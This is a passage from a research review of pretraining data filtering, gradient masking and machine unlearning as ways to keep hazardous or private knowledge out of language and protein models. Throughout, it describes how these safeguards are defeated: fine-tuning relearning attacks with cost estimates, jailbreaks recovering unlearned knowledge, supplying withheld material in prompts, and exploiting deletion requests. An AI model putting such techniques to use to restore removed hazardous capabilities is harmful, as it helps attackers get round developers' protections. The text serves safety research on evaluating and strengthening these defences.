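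Document filtering's advantage over unlearning is much smaller here than in *Deep Ignorance*. Several differences between the experiments might explain this. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford chose a threshold that balanced missed documents against wrongly removed ones. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological threats, so more of it probably remained in the documents the filter kept. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, whichever method the developer uses, although RMU weakens fastest.

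In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested filtering on models that work with proteins and found that it was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning.

### Going beyond removal

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether training filtered models on false information would slow an attacker more than filtering alone. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous-topic papers with errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. One version looked plausible to a non-expert, and the other replaced the dangerous content with garbled high-school biology. The filtered models became slightly slower to learn the real material on one measure, but their scores on the hazardous questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological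 language to exploit clues in the test.

More recently, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, improved on filtering alone by combining it with gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make unwanted text less likely. They alternated gradient ascent with ordinary pretraining on the filtered data. In a model with one billion weights, an attacker had to fine-tune on over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical articles. The trade-off between resistance to fine-tuning and damage to other knowledge also improved in larger models.

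Filtering out a page gives it zero influence on the weights, which is part of filtering's appeal for private data. Gradient ascent on the page loses this advantage because it changes the weights in response to the page. That hardly matters for the laboratory technique, where the aim is to keep the model from being useful, but gradient ascent could leave a trace of a phone number.

### Dangerous information in the prompt

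Filtering can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of papers on hazardous topics. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did badly even then, because the method interferes with processing the subject as well as recalling it. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone.

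The combined defences failed when an attacker fine-tuned the model on the hazardous-topic papers and also put an abstract in the prompt. Every model that O'Brien and colleagues tested could then answer questions from the abstract, including the models with all the defences. This is the most serious result in the study for open-weight models, since anyone who can download a model can do both.

The test measures only whether a model can find an answer in a short text. It doesn't show that a filtered model could work out why an experiment failed, which might take background knowledge that no single abstract contains. On the other hand, the argument that a person could use a search engine has weakened since 2025. A model that finds papers, reads them and works through a long task on its own can help someone who wouldn't know what to do with the search results.

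Developers of closed models have more options. They can monitor what users paste in, and Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering would make this easier. A model that lacks the knowledge has to reason at length before it answers, which gives a monitoring program more text to check. Developers could also offer the filtered model to the public and give only trusted users access to the missing material, either through a restricted database, as O'Brien and colleagues propose, or through a second version of the model trained on it.

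### Refusing what a model doesn't know

A common objection to filtering is that a model needs training data about a danger in order to refuse requests related to it. A model trained without material on dangerous virology might not recognise a request for help with it, and later refusal training would then be less effective.

The best evidence for this comes from work on toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on less toxic or harmful text and then given safety training were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than unfiltered ones. One of them, *Safety Pretraining* (2025), rewrites unsafe web text into safer narratives and adds examples of refusals to the pretraining data, rather than relying on deletion. When O'Brien and colleagues tested two of its 1.7-billion-weight models, the filtered one was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning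 and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

They explain the difference from their own results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. Explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special facts, and a model can pick up the habit from almost any text. Filtering should therefore work on knowledge but often fail on propensities. This explanation is a hypothesis, but later work fits it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data often fails to remove the behaviour.

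Rathi and Radford tested directly whether the objection holds for knowledge. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then gave them new questions of both kinds.

- The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions.
- The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model and also left ordinary questions alone.
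- The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

The objection fails for token removal in this experiment but partly holds for document filtering, the method that *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic used. The document-filtered model did better when Rathi and Radford trained it to refuse with a single symbol instead of a sentence, so the problem may come partly from how they taught it to refuse.

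Their explanation is that a model can refuse questions about an unfamiliar subject, such as medicine, without understanding it, because it only has to detect words it never learned to predict. As evidence, they report that simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones.

The same classifiers did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease in small token-filtered models. A developer could therefore probably train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to answer questions about strokes while refusing questions about viruses. Similarly, a model trained to refuse an attacker's questions about the laboratory technique would also refuse a vaccine researcher's.

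## What it costs to teach a model what was withheld

Filtering means it takes more text to teach a model a withheld subject, but it is hard to tell how much more because the published figures range from about 75,000 words to more than 200 million.

### Two filters, 3,000 times apart

The heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi needed only 100,000 tokens to undo document filtering in a model with one billion weights. The two attacks had different targets, so these figures don't by themselves show that the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is at least 3,000 times harder to undo.

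O'Brien and colleagues measured accuracy on WMDP questions, which ask for particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted the fine-tuning tokens needed to match an unfiltered model's loss. The loss covers every token in an article, including ordinary words and stock phrases, so a model can lower it by learning how medical papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi didn't fine-tune the unfiltered model on PubMed, so it didn't get this benefit. And 0.10 million tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too short to cover much medicine. Most of the recovery probably came from learning the articles' style and vocabulary.

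An experiment on Wikipedia supports this explanation. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia without its biology articles. They then fine-tuned it on biology until its loss on other biology articles matched an unfiltered model's. This took 85 million tokens, about 700 times the 0.12 million that Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with 224 million weights needed. The Wikipedia model had no new style to learn, because its pretraining and fine-tuning used the same kind of article. Model size, filtering method and type of target don't explain the gap, since the models were close in size and both teams filtered whole documents and used loss as the target.

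The teams also tuned their attacks differently. For each model, Glarou and Jaggi used the learning rate and schedule that reached the target with the fewest tokens. Shilov and colleagues' attack used 260,000 tokens of biology text at every step, more than the entire attack that undid Glarou and Jaggi's filter. Smaller batches might have undone the Wikipedia filter with much less text. Researchers can only measure how much text was needed by the best attack they tried, so a poorly tuned attack makes a safeguard look stronger than it is.

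| Study | Weights | Attacker's text | Target | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Papers on hazardous biology | Accuracy on WMDP questions | More than 300 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Wikipedia, half of it biology | Loss on Wikipedia biology | 85 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | PubMed articles | Loss on PubMed articles | 0.10 million |

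Researchers can also fix the size of the attack and measure how much knowledge comes back. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned filtered models on about 0.5 million tokens from each withheld subject. That is five times as much text as Glarou and Jaggi needed for full recovery, yet it made little difference to the largest filtered models. The pretraining data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the withheld ones, so here too the models had little left to learn about style.

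Ratios within one study are more reliable than totals from different studies, because a single team usually keeps the target and the attacker's text the same. But the ratios also vary between studies, even when both teams withhold medicine from the same collection of web text and attack with PubMed articles. Undoing token removal took almost nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest model, and about twice as many in Glarou and Jaggi's.

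### Filtering a protein model

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, rather than text. Developers typically release the models' weights, and AISI notes that some have cited filtering to justify this.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) details the experiments that AISI summarised. Researchers from AISI and several other institutions pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models. They compared four nested filters. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

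Filtering mainly harmed performance on viral proteins. In the models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, while the loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any size. The effect on viral proteins was also larger in larger models. Scaling from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions about mutations in viral proteins, but models trained without viral proteins gained only 36% as much as unfiltered ones. On other proteins, they gained 99% as much.

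Removing far more data made filtering only somewhat more effective. In the 650-million-weight models, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins that the filter had removed. The largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart's loss after 14 to 24 exaFLOPs of computation (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). That is 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. These figures are ranges because the researchers tested the model only at intervals during fine-tuning. The models with 650 million weights needed 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, or about $15. Fine-tuning made these smaller models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but the decline was tiny compared with what they regained.

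Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They put a full fine-tuning run at close to ten hours on one H200 chip, or about $50. *Deep Ignorance* reports 17 hours on two chips, which would cost more, but Maiwald and colleagues take that time to cover four separate runs. A rough calculation supports their estimate of the time per run. Fine-tuning 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 13 exaFLOPs, which is roughly ten hours on an H100 at the speed they assume.

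"Reversing" slightly overstates the result, since the filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one when the attack ended. But an attacker could double the length of the attack for another $50.

These prices cover only computing time. The attacker also needs suitable data and the skill to fine-tune a model, and Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers may have neither. Protein data is easy to get because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Data for language models may be harder to get. For example, the WMDP collection that O'Brien and colleagues used is available only to people who register. Skill is becoming less of an obstacle now that coding agents can do much of the engineering. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists help with removing safeguards as one way that language models could add to the risk from open-weight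 biological models.

In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. Their tests measure predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The only attack they tried was ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, so other attacks may need fewer resources.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took more computation in larger models, and suggest that the computation required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. They also report that larger models needed a greater share of their pretraining tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found the opposite.

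Part of the disagreement comes from the training totals each team divided by. The protein models all trained on the same 315 billion tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford gave each model about 20 tokens per weight, so their largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as their smallest. If those two models had needed the same number of tokens to recover, the largest model's share would have been about one-thirtieth of the smallest's.

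Glarou and Jaggi's results for document filtering show how much the choice matters. Between their smallest model, with 113 million weights, and their largest, with 1.03 billion:

- the fine-tuning tokens needed fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million
- the share of pretraining tokens fell about twelvefold
- the computation rose about sevenfold, because each token costs more to process in a larger model.

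The last of these matters most for the price, because an attacker pays for the computation. The share of pretraining is more useful for comparing the attacker's effort with the developer's.

Larger protein models also seemed to need more tokens, so the choice of measure doesn't explain everything. Maiwald and colleagues explain that larger models learn faster from each step of fine-tuning but have more to regain, since filtering leaves them further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. The evidence is weaker for the largest model. With 3 billion weights, it uses 4.1 times as much computation per token as the model with 650 million. When computation is converted to tokens, the larger model needed between 0.75 and 1.4 times as many as the smaller one to recover, so it may not have needed more.

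### Training against the removed documents

A filter normally discards the documents it removes. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, uses some of them to push the model away from the subject during pretraining.

1. A classifier ranks the web documents by medical content. The filter removes the highest-ranked ones until they account for 20% of all tokens.
2. The model pretrains on the remaining text.
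3. After every 50 ordinary steps, the program takes one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical part of the removed text, which makes up 5% of the original collection.

The update in step 3 is

θ ← Update(θ, ∇L_F(θ); c·η)

where θ is the weights, η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. L_F is the usual loss on the removed documents with its sign reversed, so lowering L_F makes those documents less likely. With plain gradient descent, the rule would be θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ_F(θ), where ℓ_F is the ordinary loss. Glarou and Jaggi used c = 5 for most models and c = 3 for the largest.

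"Update" stands for one step of an optimiser, the program that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Optimisers usually keep a running average of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. In one test on a model with 113 million weights, sharing the averages made the model slightly easier to restore. Suppression looked far stronger at first, with the loss on medical articles rising by 13.8 instead of 0.75, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also raised the loss on biology by 14.1 instead of 0.75.

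The table shows how many PubMed tokens, in millions, an attacker needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU, the unlearning method, to models they had already filtered, so the RMU row doesn't show the effect of unlearning alone.

| Method | 113M weights | 224M | 521M | 1.03B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
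| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, DETER's 20-fold gain over document filtering came with modest side effects. The model's loss on general web text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, but it did somewhat worse on biology questions than the document-filtered model.

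The attack still costs very little. Training on 2.09 million tokens takes about 40 seconds on an H100, assuming six operations per weight per token and the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume. DETER therefore raised the price of the attack from a fraction of a cent to about four cents. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the budgets are small, and note that 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of the number of tokens used in pretraining.

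The 20-fold ratio would matter more if it also held where recovery is already expensive. A 20-fold increase would raise the cost of the $50 attack on *Deep Ignorance* to about $1,000, which might deter a casual user but not a determined one. Nobody has tested this, and the ratio may depend on the target. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested their two largest models on medical questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering but had lost its advantage over token filtering by the end. They haven't yet tried DETER on top of token filtering, which might work better than either alone.

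DETER also makes some classifier errors more harmful. If the classifier mistakes an ordinary document for a highly medical one, the model may fail to learn from that document and also train against it.

### Confining knowledge to weights that a developer can delete

Another approach lets the model learn the withheld subject but controls which weights store it. After training, the developer deletes those weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general technique, which uses a mask to limit which weights each piece of data can change.

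Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. In the Wikipedia experiment, they set aside one of each layer's 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units, which process that information at each token. They divided the training text into three groups.

- For text labelled as biology, the program computes the gradient as usual, then sets it to zero for all weights outside the reserved part. The text can change only the reserved weights.
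- For text labelled as safe, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to work without them.
- For everything else, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

This design is meant to cope with labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. With masking, the reserved weights have already specialised in biology by the time many of the missed articles come up in training, so those articles also mostly change the reserved weights, an effect researchers call absorption.

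Shilov and colleagues measured absorption on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Spanish is an easy case, however, because almost any word identifies it. A passage about the laboratory technique inside an ordinary biology paper would be much harder to separate.

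The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic because the labels came from Wikipedia's own article classifier. Shilov and colleagues compared masking against two filters, a weak one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how many biology tokens the attack needed to bring each model to the unfiltered model's loss.

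| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking withstood seven times as much fine-tuning as unlearning, but no more than strict filtering did. Its small lead over weak filtering may be misleading, because the masked model was slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, so that both were equally good at other subjects. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the two models relearned the withheld material at the same rate.

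The main advantage of masking is that the model keeps more of its knowledge of related sciences. Before any fine-tuning, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model but better at the related sciences than the strictly filtered one. Masking needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

Masking is a poor substitute for a filter when the information to withhold is a phone number. Deleting the reserved weights may leave a trace of the page that lists the number, because those weights were active while the model trained on unlabelled text and could have slightly influenced the other weights.

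### Masking in larger models

Shilov and colleagues' largest model had only 254 million weights, but Roland and colleagues tested a related method on models with 50 million to 5 billion. Their method adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Training on text about a subject always updates that subject's modules, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. The developer can then switch each subject's modules on or off.

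One training run with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language provides 16 combinations of knowledge, while filtering would need a separate run for each combination. A company could let approved virologists use the virology module and switch it off for everyone else. It would have to delete the module before releasing the weights publicly.

At every size, a model with its modules switched off behaved much like a filtered one. As the models grew, both fell further behind an unfiltered model on the withheld subjects, and the fixed attack of 0.5 million tokens recovered less. That attack is a smaller share of pretraining for a larger model, so some of the apparent gain in resistance comes from keeping the attack the same size. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion weights, and one result at 5 billion did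 not fit the trend.

Masking did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues left half of the training data for an 800-million-weight model unlabelled. The filtered model then predicted the withheld subjects as well as an ordinary model did 85% of the way through its training, while the model with modules matched an ordinary model at 60%. Neither figure could be close to zero, since general English makes any scientific text easier to predict. But the model with modules may also have learned something about the subjects themselves, and we can't tell from the loss whether that knowledge would be useful to an attacker.

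Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. That training could strengthen or weaken it.

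## Unlearning without a proof

Filtering and masking work only if the developer decides what to withhold before pretraining. Often the problem appears later, when a finished model recites someone's phone number or turns out to know the laboratory technique. Certified unlearning can't yet handle a large language model, so the developer has to use approximate unlearning, which means editing the weights and then testing whether the edit worked. This usually takes only a short fine-tuning run on a sample of the unwanted material, the forget set, and a sample of what the model should keep, the retain set.

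### Making unwanted text less likely

DETER uses gradient ascent during pretraining, but it is also the simplest way to make a finished model unlearn the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the loss it minimises as

L_GA(θ) = E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt from the forget set, y is the response to forget, π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives that response, and E is the average over the forget set.

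This loss has no lowest point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. Even when the model gives the phone number a probability close to zero, each step can still change the weights about as much as before. Zhang and colleagues tried gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The model's general performance soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. Its forgetting score improved briefly and then fell too, because the score compares the model with one retrained without the biographies to be forgotten, and that model wouldn't write gibberish.

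Many developers therefore add ordinary training on the retain set, a combination known as gradient difference. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget loss itself:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)]

where π_ref is the original model and β is a setting. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by dropping the preferred answer. In effect, NPO multiplies each gradient ascent step by

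2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where r is the response's current probability divided by its original one. This factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it has shrunk to about 0.02 by the time the response is 100 times less likely, so the pushing nearly stops. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. On TOFU, it was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half the authors or more, while earlier ones struggled with a tenth.

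Both losses depend only on the model's outputs. NPO stops lowering the phone number's probability once the number has become unlikely, whether or not the weights still encode it.

### Scrambling the model's internal activity

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Li and colleagues introduced it together with the WMDP test. Its loss has two terms:

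L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = E[(1/n) Σₜ ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²], averaged over the forget set

L_retain = E[(1/n) Σₜ ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²], averaged over the retain set

M_new(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer of the model being edited, M_old(t) is the same activation in the original model, and n is the number of tokens in the passage. The vector u is a fixed random vector of length 1, and c sets how far to push the activations along it.

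The forget term pulls the activation for every hazardous token towards the same long, meaningless vector, which later layers process poorly. The retain term penalises any change in the activations for harmless text, and α sets the balance between the two. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) finds that the method works when c is larger than the usual length of the forget-set activations.

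Li and colleagues updated only three layers, which saved memory. They used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected harmless biology text for it, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, since similar text could reteach what the method was removing. They didn't remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

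Circuit breaking has a similar aim but no random target. It turns the activations on the forget set until they are at right angles to the original ones, and holds the activations on the retain set in place. A related method, MLP Breaking, does this to the output of the part of each layer that researchers think stores facts. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its forget loss as

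L = E[Σₜ ReLU(⟨h(t), h₀(t)⟩ / ‖h₀(t)‖²)]

where h₀(t) is the original output for token t and h(t) is the new one. The inner product ⟨h(t), h₀(t)⟩ is zero when the two are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so turning further earns nothing. Circuit breaking uses almost the same formula but counts only the angle, not the length.

### Early claims and early attacks

When Li and colleagues announced the first version of RMU in 2024, they wrote that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a model entirely, and that even jailbreaks could not bring it out. Within months, some of the same researchers recovered part of that knowledge with handwritten jailbreaks. Later that year, Łucki and colleagues recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge with both jailbreaks and brief fine-tuning. Their paper, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), describes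 RMU as behaving like a switch that is very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, RMU distorts the activations for every later token. This suggests that the knowledge is still there when nothing triggers the distortion.

In 2025, Che and colleagues argued that evaluators can test a model's capabilities more rigorously by tampering with it as well as prompting it. Resistance to fine-tuning has since become the main standard for judging whether unlearning is robust.

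### Testing with facts the attacker doesn't have

Fine-tuning attacks can be hard to interpret. If an attacker trains a model on virology papers and it then answers virology questions, the papers may have retaught it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by testing the model on facts that were not in the attacker's data:

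1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events.
2. Divide them into five groups of 157 and apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four groups, using multiple-choice questions with the correct answers.
4. Test it on the fifth group.

Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. If unlearning had removed both facts, fine-tuning on the first could not restore the second, and accuracy on the fifth group would stay near the 25% expected from guessing. But if unlearning had only taught the model not to give such answers, fine-tuning on some of them could make it give the others again. When accuracy on the fifth group recovers, the answers must have come from the weights, because the attacker's data doesn't contain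 them.

Deeb and Roger also formally define removal as zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the training data had reflected this, the weights after successful unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

The experiments tested gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Besides the years, they used general exam questions and a version of the WMDP test without overlapping questions. Each method's strength was set so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. After the attack, the model's accuracy on facts from pretraining was at least 88% of its original level for every method.

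That figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 68%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 60%. Counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, the attack would have recovered about 81% of the knowledge. The attack still recovered most of the years even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

An attacker trying to recover the laboratory technique may therefore not need all the relevant papers. Fine-tuning on some of them could restore details the model learned from others.

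### Objections to the test

Perfectly removing a subject might leave a gap so distinctive that the model could fill it in after a little related training. This is plausible for the plot of a novel, where each event limits what can happen next. But the model can't reconstruct an exact year unless the weights still contain information about it. And if attackers could easily recover the facts from the gap, the method would give little protection anyway. For example, if a developer replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker who noticed could reverse the model's answers.

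The facts might also be less independent than they look. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these people scored at most 31.2% on the fifth group after training on the other four, so it learned little about the fifth group from the attack itself.

The one encouraging result for unlearning came from experiments with the same invented people. When Deeb and Roger first taught the model the birth years through fine-tuning, gradient difference and training on wrong answers kept the recovery rate below 35%, although RMU still failed. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. The result probably isn't explained by random facts being easy to remove because nothing else in the model depends on them, since the years of real events are almost as isolated and those came back. If fine-tuning does make only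 shallow changes, TOFU may make unlearning look more thorough than it is, because its biographies also enter the model through fine-tuning. The evidence for this comes from a single dataset.

Failing to recover facts doesn't prove they are gone. If a method hid each fact separately, training on some of them might not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case. They taught the model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to some of those years by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the targeted birth years but stayed at 82% on the rest. The attack brought accuracy on the targeted years back to 83%.

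They also recovered facts from a model trained with RepNoise, a method meant to resist fine-tuning, although this took a wide search over learning rates. A better method of this kind could defeat the test. In principle, a developer could build a model that recalls the facts only when the prompt contains a password, and the test would fail to detect them.

### Why relearning is fast

Xiao and colleagues trace the problem to how models represent text. Activations have thousands of dimensions, but most of their variation lies along a few directions, called the dominant components, which reflect what many passages have in common. The many minor components carry details of particular passages. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and a fine-tuning attack often reversed more than 90% of that change. Because different facts share the dominant components, retraining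 on some facts also restores others.

In a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change that an attack reverses along one direction:

share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. A direction with one hundredth of the variance takes 100 times as many steps to restore. The derivation assumes that the weights change only slightly, so it explains the pattern but doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail.

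Their method, minor component unlearning, subtracts the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They combined it with an earlier method called CIR, which removes shared directions from each weight update. They used Deeb and Roger's attack, which tests the model on facts that the attacker didn't have. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the attack.

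| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor components | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

With the full combination, the attack raised accuracy only slightly above guessing, and the model's score on MMLU, the general exam, fell by less than two points. RMU lowered the same score by between 8 and 20 points. The combination is a large improvement on the methods of 2024.

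Most of the improvement came from CIR. Targeting minor components without CIR hardly helped RMU on cybersecurity, where accuracy after the attack fell only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The attack was also small, using at most several hundred facts, so it doesn't show how well the model would resist an attack with the 300 million tokens of papers that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. Xiao and colleagues add that they focused on fine-tuning attacks, and that jailbreaks or compressing the weights might still restore the knowledge.

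Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, offer another explanation. They give each weight a score for its effect on an unwanted answer:

A = θ · ∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ

A positive score means that the weight helps produce the answer. They argue that ordinary unlearning leaves many of these weights alone and turns other, inactive weights into suppressors. Later fine-tuning easily disturbs the suppressors, and the answer returns. Their method therefore restricts how much weights with a zero or negative score can change, so that unlearning has to act on the weights that produce the answer. It also restricts how much weights that matter for general ability can change.

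Their attack fine-tuned the unlearned model on a random fifth of the forget set. They tested it on Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model. After unlearning with their method, the attack raised accuracy on WMDP biology from 30.9% to 31.5% and on cybersecurity from 29.8% to 31.0%. After unlearning with gradient ascent, it raised accuracy from 36.7% to 42.3% on biology and from 37.4% to 45.1% on cybersecurity.

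But CIR did nearly as well, with final scores less than one point higher on both subjects. The new method also used CIR's unlearning loss in this experiment, so the results are weak evidence that blocking suppressors makes much difference.

### Damage to other knowledge

Overlapping representations can also make unlearning remove too much. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that a model may represent two people, companies or concepts in nearly the same direction even when they have no obvious connection. Removing one then damages the other. An attacker could exploit this by filing legitimate deletion requests for names that overlap with a target they are not allowed to delete. The attack worked on two model families, even when the attacker could not access the weights and had to look for overlaps in a related model. The damage is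 easy to miss because the model often still answers fluently but gets the facts wrong.

If a developer repairs the damage by retraining the model on the damaged subject, the related subject that was deleted may come back too. Li, Zhu and colleagues first separated the model's representations of the two subjects and then restored the damaged one. This recovered most of the lost knowledge while keeping the requested deletions suppressed. A developer who deletes a phone number on request would therefore need to check that later repairs haven't brought it back.

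*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) accepts damage to the model's other abilities and makes it forget everything outside a chosen domain. The method trains the model to give every possible next token about the same probability in text it generates itself, while also training it normally on, for example, medical questions. This removes the need to list everything dangerous. Its tests put harmful questions inside 20 kinds of jailbreak prompt that had not appeared in training. On one set of questions, the attacks' success rate against Llama 3.2 1B fell from 52.5% to zero, while ordinary unlearning on a list of harmful examples lowered it to 21.0%. Average accuracy on medical exams hardly changed, going from 36.7% to 36.1%.

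Part of this protection comes from a separate check that replaces near-random output with a fixed refusal. The results also cover only prompting, so they don't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the approach for specialised models, not general assistants. Even a specialised model that retains medical knowledge might retain some of the virology behind the laboratory technique.

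### Copying the behaviour into a new model

All these methods try to remove knowledge from the weights of an existing model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces some or all of the weights.

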